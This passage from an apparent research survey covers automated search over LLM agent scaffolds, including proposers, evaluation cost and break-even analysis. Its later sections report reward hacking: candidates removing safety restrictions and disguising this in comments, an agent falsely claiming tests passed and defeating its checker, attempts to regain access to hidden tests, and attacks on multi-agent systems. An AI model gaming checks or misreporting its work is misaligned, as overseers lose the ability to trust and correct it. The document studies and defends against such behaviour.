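| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5 | 0.16 | 56 |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6 | 0.02 | 61 |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working skeleton | 0.0 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple shell loop | 24.1 | 0.13 | 34 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode, slower build | 38.0 | 0.02 | 39 |

The gain shrinks as the seed improves, even though the formula already adjusts for better seeds having less room to improve. The final score is still higher with a better seed, so it is better to start from the strongest scaffold available, even if the gain is small. Reporting only the gain over the seed makes a poor seed look like the better choice.

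Results varied by proposer, which the averages don't show. Starting from the working research agent on GAIA, Opus 5 in Claude Code still raised the score by 0.19, to about 67%. Terra made the same agent slightly worse on average.

A search may gain little even when its seed could be improved a lot. The OpenCode build used as a Terminal-Bench seed ran slowly and timed out on 45 of 111 runs. The standard version timed out on 9 and scored 60.7%, so the searches either missed a large improvement or could not make it within the rules.

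### What the proposer should see

In a text classification experiment, Lee and colleagues varied what the Meta-Harness proposer could read about earlier candidates. The table gives accuracy on the search set.

| Information about earlier candidates | Median candidate (%) | Best candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

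With traces, the median candidate was better than the best candidate under either of the other conditions. Summaries did not help, possibly because whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before the proposer has formed a theory about the failure. The experiment covers one kind of task, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated searches, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

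Two other experiments also suggest that past traces help the optimiser. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, success on 50 test tasks fell from 36% to 18% when the optimiser lost its record of what each function in the scaffold had done. That change also removed the limit on edit size, and each version ran only once, so the traces may not explain the whole drop. *AT-AT* (2026), which rewrites an agent's tools, reaches the same conclusion from an ablation.

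In the experiment by El and colleagues described earlier, a proposer did worse when shown every earlier design than when shown only the seven seeds, which seems to show that more information does harm. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, where the final scaffold scored 41.2% with the full archive and 51.8% without it. On the other three datasets, the gap was between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The archive also lowered the general quality of the proposals. On MGSM, the 15 best designs averaged 22.4% on the training questions with the full archive and 39.8% without it.

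The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. El and colleagues varied the number of designs in GPT-4o's prompt, which included no traces, while Lee and colleagues varied whether a much stronger coding agent could open the traces. More examples of mediocre code may distract a proposer, while evidence about why a particular run failed can guide it.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, proposers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output had lower gains on all four tasks, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.75. These correlations don't establish that reading more caused the lower gains, because the study didn't control how much each proposer read, and the models differ in how much they read.

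| Proposer | Share of actions spent reading evaluation output (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 4.9 |

The strongest model read the least and the weakest read the most, so the correlation could arise even if reading helped every model. A stronger model may, for example, need less evidence to find a fault. The benchmark also provides little evidence about traces in particular, because only 7 of the 180 searches requested full ones. All the proposers could see which development tasks had failed, which may have been enough to locate most faults. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the ablation by Lee and colleagues, but it suggests that access to traces matters less when the proposer has a result for each task.

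In these searches, proposers that edited more parts of the scaffold, such as the prompt, the retry rules and the retrieval method, had higher gains on every task. But in every OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus search, Opus 5 edited all eight parts that the benchmark tracked, so the number of parts edited may just reflect which model was strongest.

A comparison within each model avoids this problem. When the same model in the same coding agent wrote twice as many tokens on the same task, its gain changed by −0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.029. Letting a proposer write more is therefore unlikely to help much.

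One scaffold search on BrowseComp-Plus shows how a change can target a specific failure. A test question asked for the title of a 1980s television episode about a smuggler with diplomatic immunity. The seed's search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document, and the title was deep inside a fan blog that opened with a different subject. The blog appeared in the results at least 25 times in each round of testing, but the agent never opened it and guessed a wrong title. Opus 5 changed the tool to also show the passage that best matched the query. The agent's first search then returned the title, and it answered correctly in all three attempts. The same revision also changed the prompt and allowed several queries at once, so the added passage may not fully explain the improvement.

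### Writing good changes and benefiting from them

A better proposer does not always produce a better result. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin and colleagues scored models separately as proposers and as targets. A model's proposer score was the average gain it produced for three target models, and its target score was the largest gain it got from any of three proposers.

The seven models were almost equally good as proposers. The gap between the best and the worst was at most 3.1 points on any of the three benchmarks, and no model led on all of them. Qwen3-235B was the best proposer for SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, but the worst for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, with an average gain of 0.6. On SkillsBench, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

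Writing down a missing step takes little ability once someone has noticed it. In one SkillsBench task, an Opus 4.6 agent repeatedly failed to filter out one type of event and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill that listed the same steps, including the filter, and the agent scored 1.0 with either skill.

The target model affected scores far more than the proposer did. On MCP-Atlas, changing the proposer moved a target model's final score by at most 5.1 points, while Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B were 36 points apart before any changes. The strongest target model with its worst proposer still beat the weakest target model with its best proposer by 18.6 to 35.2 points, depending on the benchmark.

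The two weaknesses described in the previous section, failing to open a skill and failing to follow it, are separate problems. Qwen3-235B opened a skill as often as Opus 4.6 but followed it in only 35% of those runs, less than half as often as Opus. Weaker models also follow the instructions less closely as a run goes on. A judge model scored how closely models followed a skill on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

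*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that a skill that helps frontier models does not help weak ones or makes them worse. It recommends telling the proposer how weak models tend to fail, because weak proposers did not keep their gains when given only the failed runs.

Lin and colleagues conclude that money should go to the target model rather than the proposer. This seems to conflict with *HarnessOpt-Bench*, where the choice of proposer changed the average OfficeQA gain from 0.24 to 0.63. The results probably differ because the proposers had different tasks. Lin and colleagues let the proposer edit only skills, prompts and memories within a fixed procedure. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the proposer had to rebuild a weak program and plan its own experiments, which is much harder than writing down a missing step.

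The scoring also narrows the gap between proposers in the study by Lin and colleagues. Each task is scored using the scaffold as it was before being updated with evidence from that task. The first batch therefore runs with the seed scaffold for every proposer, and later batches run with partly improved versions. Testing the finished scaffolds on new tasks might have separated the proposers more clearly.

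### Training a proposer for the job

Training might make a model better at proposing changes to code. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to run machine-learning experiments, using tasks built from past Kaggle competitions and scientific papers. The model first learned from the records of stronger models. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded its decisions after each experiment rather than at the end of a run that could last 12 hours. Its medal rate on a benchmark of Kaggle competitions rose from 37.9% to 72.7%.

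They then tested it on scaffold search, which by their account was not part of its training. The task was to write a scaffold for GPT-4.1 nano that solves AIME problems with at most ten model calls per problem. The search used the 30 problems from 2025, and the test used those from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

| Proposer or scaffold | Search score (%) | Test score (%) | Calls per test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
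| One call | 21.1 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Vote of five | 24.4 | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| Untrained base model | 28.9 | 23.3 | 5.7 |
| MLExpert before reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| MLExpert | 46.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 9.4 |

Training the small model nearly doubled the test score of the resulting scaffold, bringing it to about the level reached with much larger models. Each row comes from a single search, so the order of the last three is uncertain, but the trained model scored about 20 points higher than the base model. The gap is just as wide on the 2026 problems, which appeared after this version of GPT-4.1 nano was released.

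In an earlier experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, searches for the same target model, also limited to ten calls, could not beat a majority vote. In Du and colleagues' results, the scaffolds from the better proposers scored at least 13 points above a vote of five. Most of these scaffolds used more calls than the vote, but the one that MLExpert wrote before reinforcement learning beat it with 3.5 calls per problem. With stronger proposers, search can probably now beat a majority vote, although Du and colleagues did not test a vote of ten.

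The additional accuracy from reinforcement learning required many extra calls at run time. The later scaffold solves 5.6 percentage points more problems but makes 4.9 more calls per problem, or about 87 extra calls for each additional correct answer.

### Cheaper evaluation

Running candidates on tasks usually accounts for most of a search's cost, and many of those runs don't help to compare the candidates, because either all of them solve the task or none do. In the searches that *Task-CoEvolve* analyses, more than 70% of the tasks were of this kind or close to it.

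The method therefore runs each candidate on a small sample and favours tasks on which earlier candidates disagreed. The sampling weight of task $t$ is

$$w_t = \max\big(\bar p_t(1-\bar p_t),\, \ell_t\big) + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n_t}},$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the average success rate on the task so far and $n_t$ is the number of results behind it. A task with a success rate of 50% gets 0.25 from the first term, one with 90% gets 0.09, and one that every candidate solves gets nothing. The small constant $\ell_t$ keeps unsolved tasks in play, because a later candidate might solve them. The last term favours tasks with few results.

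A plain average over such a sample would be misleading, because some kinds of task turn up much more often than others. Let $\pi_t$ be the chance that task $t$ enters the sample $S$, and $x_t$ the candidate's result on it. For text classification, the method estimates the full score as

$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_{t\in S} x_t/\pi_t}{\sum_{t\in S} 1/\pi_t}.$$

If a candidate solves a task that had an 80% chance of selection and fails one that had a 20% chance, its plain average is 50%. Weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability gives an estimate of $1.25/6.25 = 20\%$, because the rarely chosen task represents more of the tasks that the sample left out.

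This can go badly wrong when a very easy task with a tiny $\pi_t$ happens to be in the sample. In one Terminal-Bench search, a candidate that solved one of its three tasks got an estimate of 85.9%. For that benchmark the method starts from past success rates and adjusts for surprises:

$$\hat S = \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bar p_t + \frac1N\sum_{t\in S}\frac{x_t-\bar p_t}{\pi_t}.$$

With this version, solving a task that every earlier candidate solved leaves the estimate unchanged.

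On text classification, searches that ran a sample of 20% of the tasks reached a final test accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 48.6% for searches that ran every task. Three searches per method are too few to call that an improvement, but there is no sign of a loss. With 7% of the tasks, accuracy was 47.6%. Keeping the same 20% sample throughout gave 47.2%, while drawing a new random 20% for each iteration, with no weighting or adjustment, gave 48.2%. Changing the sample therefore provided about half of the gain from 47.2% to 49.3%.

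The estimates are useful but rough. At the 20% budget, their rank correlation with the true validation scores was 0.62, and the candidate with the best estimate ranked 12th out of 60 by true score. At 7%, the correlation was only 0.13.

The table shows the cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the target model. The better of the two seeds passed 52.8% of the tasks.

| Search | Runs | Cost of runs | Hours | Tasks passed (%) |
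|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 tasks each time | 890 | $117 | 22.2 | 62.9 |
| 20%, fixed sample | 180 | $12 | 11.9 | 55.1 |
| 20%, new random sample each time | 180 | $8 | 9.6 | 59.6 |
| 20%, Task-CoEvolve | 180 | $30 | 11.5 | 61.8 |

Task-CoEvolve comes within one task of the full search for about a quarter of the money. It costs almost four times as much as random sampling with the same number of runs, because the tasks on which candidates disagree tend to be long. It beats random sampling by two tasks out of 89, based on one search with each method. The run counts exclude the 178 initial runs that score the two seeds on every task. With those included, Task-CoEvolve uses two thirds fewer runs than the full search, rather than four fifths fewer.

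### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a search costs $C$. The old scaffold costs $c_0$ per task and succeeds with probability $p_0$, the new one costs $c_1$ and succeeds with probability $p_1$, and each extra success is worth $v$. The search has paid for itself after

$$N^* = \frac{C}{v(p_1-p_0)-(c_1-c_0)}$$

tasks. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, it never does.

When accuracy stays the same, the number of tasks needed to repay a search is the search cost divided by the saving per task. HarnessFlow's scaffolds cost $0.23 per task to run, compared with $0.45 for their seeds. If such a search cost $300, the saving alone would cover it after about 1,360 tasks.

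The Terminal-Bench figures above are an example where accuracy changes. Suppose each extra solved task is worth $1 and the new scaffold costs no more to run. The full search gained 10.1 percentage points, or $0.101 per task, so it recovers its $117 cost after about 1,160 tasks. Task-CoEvolve gained 9.0 points for $30, which it recovers after about 330 tasks. Because these searches were scored on their own search tasks, the real gains may be smaller. If they are half as large, each search needs twice as many tasks to recover its cost.

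The cost of running a scaffold can matter more than the cost of the search. A run in the full search cost about $0.13. If the new scaffold doubled that, the extra $0.13 per task would exceed the $0.101 benefit, and the search would never recover its cost. If a solved task were worth $2, the search would recover its cost after about 1,600 tasks.

Better scaffolds often cost more to run. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, scaffolds with higher gains tended to use more tokens per task on three of the four benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. On OfficeQA, the scaffolds Sonnet 5 wrote in mini-SWE-agent had an average gain of 0.54 and used 0.6 million tokens per question, while those by Opus 5 gained 0.67 and used 1.8 million. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, the more accurate scaffolds cost about $1.40 for each additional correct answer. *HARBOR* (2026) caps the average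 cost per task.

$C$ should include everything spent to get a usable scaffold. The $117 above covers only the target model's runs, not the proposer's tokens or an engineer's time. If only one search in three finds a real improvement, a success costs three times as much as one search, on average. A specially trained proposer such as MLExpert also adds a share of its training cost, which is spread over all the searches it will run.

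El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer of the scaffold ADAS designed, including the cost of the search, with that of the best seed design. The designed scaffold became cheaper on only two of four datasets, DROP and MMLU. This took about 15,000 questions and happened only when the proposer saw none of its earlier designs. In every other case, no amount of use would have repaid the cost of the search.

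In the notation above, their test requires

$$N > \frac{C}{c_0\,p_1/p_0 - c_1},$$

which is the general formula with $v = c_0/p_0$. It values an extra correct answer at what the old scaffold already pays for one. The search can then pay only if accuracy rises by a larger proportion than the running cost. On MGSM, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 51.8%, or by about 35%, and the search still never paid, which implies that the cost per question rose by even more.

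That standard is strict. Even if the old scaffold costs a cent per correct answer, an extra correct answer may be worth a dollar to the person who needs it, in which case the same search could quickly repay its cost. The experiment also used GPT-3.5 on short questions, so the figure of 15,000 can't be relied on for current agents.

A search also produces many designs but normally uses only one. El and colleagues tested whether the others could help on questions the winner gets wrong. Across three searches, at least one of the 90 designs solved about 95% of the training questions, but on multiple-choice questions, 90 random guesses at each question would do that too. The designs mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so there is little to gain from choosing between them.

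Other kinds of optimisation have very different break-even points. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) turns an agent's past runs on a recurring request into a fixed program that costs about a hundredth as much per run. Three such programs would pay for themselves after 31, 41 and 50 runs. Making them ten times cheaper to run would hardly change these numbers, because they already save almost all of the agent's cost.

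*TRACER* (2026) trains a policy that decides how much of each tool's output an agent keeps in its context. Training cost $2,800 and saves about $0.117 per session, so it takes roughly 24,000 sessions to recover the cost. At 1,000 sessions a day, that takes 24 days. If discounts cut the price of input tokens from $3 to $1.70 per million, it takes 42 days. The estimate excludes the cost of the summarising model's calls and all maintenance.

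The time to break even matters because a scaffold may lose some or all of its advantage when a new model is released. The two model families in *HarnessOpt-Bench* each had a new release about every two months. At that rate, a scaffold that needs 15,000 uses to repay the cost of its search would have to handle 250 tasks a day to break even before the target model changes.

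## What happens when the search exploits the score?

A scaffold search keeps the candidates that score well, even when a high score comes from a flaw in the scoring. Zelikman and colleagues found an extreme case while testing STOP, the system that rewrites its own improver. The task was to label strings of bits, and the scorer divided the number of correct labels by the number of strings. One candidate returned its labels in an array of the wrong shape, and the scorer reported an accuracy of more than 1,000% instead of stopping with an error.

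The scorer used NumPy, a Python library for arrays. If a program compares a column of 100 labels with a row of 100 correct answers, NumPy compares every label with every answer. About half of the 10,000 comparisons match, and dividing those matches by 100 labels gives an accuracy of about 5,000%. A search would rank this candidate first, even though an engineer would notice the number at once.

A scoring flaw can decide the result of a search even if few candidates trigger it. Suppose that 1% of candidates trigger a flaw that gives them full marks, and that no other candidate gets full marks. A search that scores 60 independent candidates has a 45% chance of including at least one that triggers the flaw, and a search that scores 200 has an 87% chance. One of these candidates then wins. Rescoring it would help if its score were due to luck, but the flaw raises the score every time. Many searches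 also build new candidates from the highest-scoring ones, so later candidates can trigger the flaw more often.

A high score can mislead in at least three ways. The candidate may exploit a bug in the scorer, rely on regularities in one benchmark's format, or gain points by making something nobody measured worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly distinguishes exploiting tests and manipulating the test environment from neglecting unmeasured quality.

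### Flaws in the scorer

A search can exploit an unenforced rule much as it exploits a bug. STOP limited how often its improvers could call the model and the utility function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most improvers obeyed them at first, but the ones that ignored them scored higher, so the search kept those.

Zelikman and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose 10,000 improvements, of which 0.42% removed a safety restriction. Adding a warning made no measurable difference (0.46%). With the weaker GPT-3.5, the share was 0.12% without the warning and 0.17% with it. Even at 0.42%, a search with 60 candidates has a 22% chance of including at least one such proposal.

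*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that revised its own code to stop making false reports about tests. When its input was very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none. The researchers scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on three software tasks. One version scored 1.67 by reducing the false reports. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by defeating the check rather than solving the problem, so choosing by score would have picked the wrong version. This happened even though the agent could not see the checking code while it revised itself. Such exploitation was more frequent when the agent could see that code.

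*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to check the published records of several searches for edits that compromise how a system runs, scores, records or selects its candidates. The model flagged at least one such edit in 84.6% of iterations for ADAS, 73.6% for Hyperagents, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 18.3% for AFlow. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits, some from the first ten iterations.

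These percentages overstate the amount of cheating. The audit also counts incomplete records and results attributed to the wrong version, and it can count an edit that didn't raise any score. In a test with planted edits, Luna also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a change contains ten harmless edits and the errors are independent, Luna will flag at least one 48% of the time.

### Regularities of one benchmark

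Even a scorer that works perfectly can reward a scaffold for relying on a pattern specific to the benchmark's documents. The questions in OfficeQA Full are about 697 US Treasury documents. In these documents, a statement of units, such as "in thousands of dollars", comes directly before a table 95.2% of the time. A scaffold that always looks for units just above the table will do well, including on held-out questions about the same documents, but may fail on documents with a different layout.

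*Bad Genius* tests for this by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks while keeping their meaning. Its method, CHASE, adds a second agent, the Challenger, to an ordinary scaffold search. Each round has four steps.

1. The proposer edits the scaffold to raise its score on the search tasks.
2. The Challenger writes code that changes the presentation, such as the format of search results, and tries to remove as much of the scaffold's gain as possible. The questions, answers, evidence and scoring rule stay the same.
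3. Automatic checks reject any change that alters what a task means. CHASE tests the remaining change on fresh tasks.
4. If the gain shrinks there too, the altered benchmark joins an archive, and later scaffolds have to keep their gain on every version in it.

Let $G_{\text{rel}}$ be the scaffold's gain over the seed on the released benchmark, and $G_b$ its gain on altered version $b$. The loss is

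$$\Delta_b = G_{\text{rel}} - G_b,$$

and the experiments allowed at most 0.05, or five percentage points. Using gains instead of scores allows for changes that make the tasks harder for the seed as well.

On OfficeQA, the first scaffold gained 8.2 points on 49 search questions. The Challenger then changed how the search tool returned the text around tables, and the gain became a loss of 5.1 points. Every candidate in the second round broke the five-point limit, so the search went back to the seed. The third round found a scaffold that gained 4.1 points and stayed within the limit. The two gains amount to only four and two more correct answers, so luck may explain much of this sequence. On 76 fresh questions, the final scaffold scored 68.9% in the original format and 68.0% in the altered one, compared with 68.0% and 64.5% for the seed. The margins of error are about nine points either way.

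The synthetic benchmark Syn-Ledger gives clearer results because its designers built in the shortcuts and can remove them. The table shows scores on 208 accounting tasks that the searches had not used. HarnessEvolve is a search that checks new scaffolds on held-out tasks before accepting them.

| Method | Shortcuts present (%) | Shortcuts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1 | 19.9 |
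| HarnessCompass | 80.5 | 14.7 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Search with access to the version without shortcuts | 83.0 | 32.7 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve looks best on the original benchmark, but its gain falls from 11.7 points to 3.0 on the version without shortcuts. CHASE's gain rises from 5.3 points to 23.1, although its scaffold still fails most of the tasks. CHASE even beats the search that could use the version without shortcuts to select scaffolds, which suggests that chance differences between searches matter. The margins of error cover variation between tasks but not between repeated searches.

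The same paper reports a smaller test on SWE-Bench Pro, with 21 software tasks and five runs of each. Changing the format of the issues and the order of fields in tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8, and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. Over the 105 runs, HarnessEvolve's gain fell by five successes and CHASE's by one.

*Bad Genius* also proves a bound on how much of a gain could depend on shortcuts, provided that some combination of the archived changes would remove every shortcut. With two versions in the archive, 76 test questions and 95% confidence, the bound's margin of error is 68 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing at this scale, so the evidence for CHASE comes from the experiments.

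Whether a regularity is a flaw depends on where the scaffold will run. A company whose documents always have the units above the table would want its scaffold to look for them there.

### Costs that nobody measured

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives examples of edits that improve one metric but harm something else. A new document retrieval method may improve accuracy but make the model invent more evidence. A cheaper tool interface may weaken limits on what the agent can access, and a new checker may raise the pass rate by accepting incomplete solutions.

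The obvious remedy is to add the missing quantity to the objective, as Mukherjee and Tanjim do in MoMHa. As described earlier, searching on a weighted score for accuracy, safety and tokens produced much safer behaviour than searching on accuracy alone. Accuracy on seven kinds of task was also higher, at 0.539 compared with 0.478.

That doesn't mean safety improved without a trade-off. A search that optimises only accuracy should be able to find a scaffold at least as accurate as one found by a search with additional objectives, so something else must have helped MoMHa. Its proposer received written guidance for each kind of task, including common failures from accuracy-only runs, as well as separate safety guidance. Removing the safety guidance lowered the safety score from 0.781 to 0.716 and hardly changed accuracy, so part of the safety gain came from that guidance rather than from the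 objective.

The extra tokens needed for higher accuracy are easier to see. DSPy used more than three times as many tokens per example as MoMHa (2,229 against 672) and was 0.3 percentage points more accurate (0.542 against 0.539). Optimising accuracy first and tokens afterwards worked less well than optimising everything together. Average accuracy, with the safety tasks included, was 0.584 instead of 0.611, and each example took 95 more tokens. Mukherjee and Tanjim explain that the scaffold's structure can't change after the first stage, so the second stage can't replace two overlapping calls with one that runs only when the model's confidence is low.

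Safety can also mean withstanding an attack. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, design systems of several agents that should stay safe when an attacker takes over one of them. A designer model proposes the agents, their tools and which of them can communicate. An attacker model then rewrites one agent's instructions, tries 25 attacks and returns the five most damaging, which the designer uses to revise the system. The search maximises

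$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,q(\tau) + \eta\, s(\tau')\,\big],$$

where $q$ is the quality of a normal run $\tau$, $s$ is the safety of a run $\tau'$ under the strongest attack, and $\eta = 1$ gives them equal weight. Judge models score both from 1 to 5.

The table shows the starting systems, which already had common safeguards, and systems designed against one or three captured agents.

| Task | Starting system: safety under attack | One captured: quality | One captured: safety | Three captured: quality | Three captured: safety |
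|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Personal assistant | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Financial articles | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Writing code | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Designing against one captured agent greatly improved safety, and quality stayed close to that of a search on quality alone. In many of the resulting systems, one agent must request an action, another must draft it and a third must approve it. Designing against three captured agents lowered average quality over the four tasks from 3.7 to 2.9. The personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5, while its safety rose by only 0.2. Average safety did not rise, although these systems may have faced stronger attacks. The search also needs far more computation because it has to run every design both normally and under attack.

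The defences carried over to some attacks that the search had not used. When an attacker had to make a particular agent take a particular action, the success rate was 17% in travel planning, down from 56% with the common safeguards, and 25% in writing code, down from 47%. But MaMa's coding system resisted malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs no better than simpler defences did.

*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that how much useful work a defence blocks depends on the model and the task, and searches for safety rules fitted to both. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, its rules let the agent complete 82.8% of the useful work, and no attacks succeeded. CaMeL, an existing defence, also stopped every attack but allowed half as much useful work.

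### Hidden tests and protected scorers

Hidden tests catch scaffolds that have learned the answers to particular tasks. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the proposer searches on 160 tasks, and the benchmark scores the finished scaffold on 448 others. The best proposer, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on the hidden tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, a gain that memorised answers can't explain. But the hidden tasks come from the same five benchmarks as the search tasks, so a scaffold could still benefit from their shared formats. Hidden tests also miss bugs in the scorer, because they use the same scorer. STOP's array bug, for example, would have produced an impossible accuracy on any set of strings.

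The tests also have to stay hidden. *CoHARL* (2026), which improves a scaffold and its model together, checks each proposed scaffold for attempts to regain access to the tests. In one search, this check rejected all six proposals for such attempts. In the main search, an inspection of the code of the five accepted scaffolds found no such access. Six proposals are too few to estimate how often these attempts occur, and the paper notes that information could also leak in ways that code inspection doesn't reveal.

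A scorer that candidates can't modify prevents them from rewriting their own results. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* keeps all its safeguards outside the code the agent can edit. They include isolated sandboxes, limited network access for the proposer and a scan of traces for exploitation.

Such protection doesn't correct a scorer that is already wrong. The STOP candidate never altered the scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent defeated a check it couldn't see, because the check relied on output from the agent's own code. A judge model can also be fooled. In an early CoHARL experiment that trained a small model with both tests and a judge's ratings, the share of runs with fabricated claims of completion rose from 31% to 78% in ten training steps.

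### Reading the code and varying the evaluation

Scaffolds have an advantage over trained weights when the search exploits the score, because people can read and edit them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. The researchers ran GEPA on the model's system prompt and separately trained the model's weights with reinforcement learning. Among systems that often exploited the flaw, a monitor found the exploit stated more consistently in GEPA's prompts than in the trained models' written reasoning. Deleting the prompt passages that stated the exploit lowered the flawed reward and raised the score on what the researchers wanted.

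The experiment favoured prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and in most runs they told the optimiser to look for exploits. The model that deleted the passages was also told which exploit to remove, information that an engineer reviewing a new scaffold usually lacks.

Code is harder to review than a prompt, especially when a harmful edit is mixed in with many useful ones. Wang and colleagues planted misleading edits in real scaffold changes, paired each with a harmless edit in the same place, and asked models to find the misleading ones.

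| Auditor | Misleading edits found (%) | Harmless edits flagged (%) | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8 | 0.2 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 6.3 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2 | 9.4 | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7 | 9.3 | $244 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 83.4 | 81.2 | $4 |

The best auditors missed about one misleading edit in seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol had an advantage because it had written the planted edits. Reviewers also can't rely on the explanations in the code. When GPT-4 removed the safety restriction in STOP, it described the change in comments as a way to improve efficiency or something similar. A rule that fits only one benchmark can also look like good advice, and most reviewers would approve one such as "Check the line above the table for units".

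Varied evaluations are better at exposing such rules. CHASE varies the format of one benchmark, but researchers can also test a search's result on a different benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score and close to the result of a search on Polyglot itself, so most of what it had learned was useful beyond SWE-bench. The agent from the Polyglot search raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, far less than a direct search did. This weak transfer doesn't prove that the Polyglot search exploited its score, because repairing a large project needs different tools from solving a short exercise. CHASE avoids this ambiguity by keeping the tasks the same, but it tests only the format changes that the Challenger generates.
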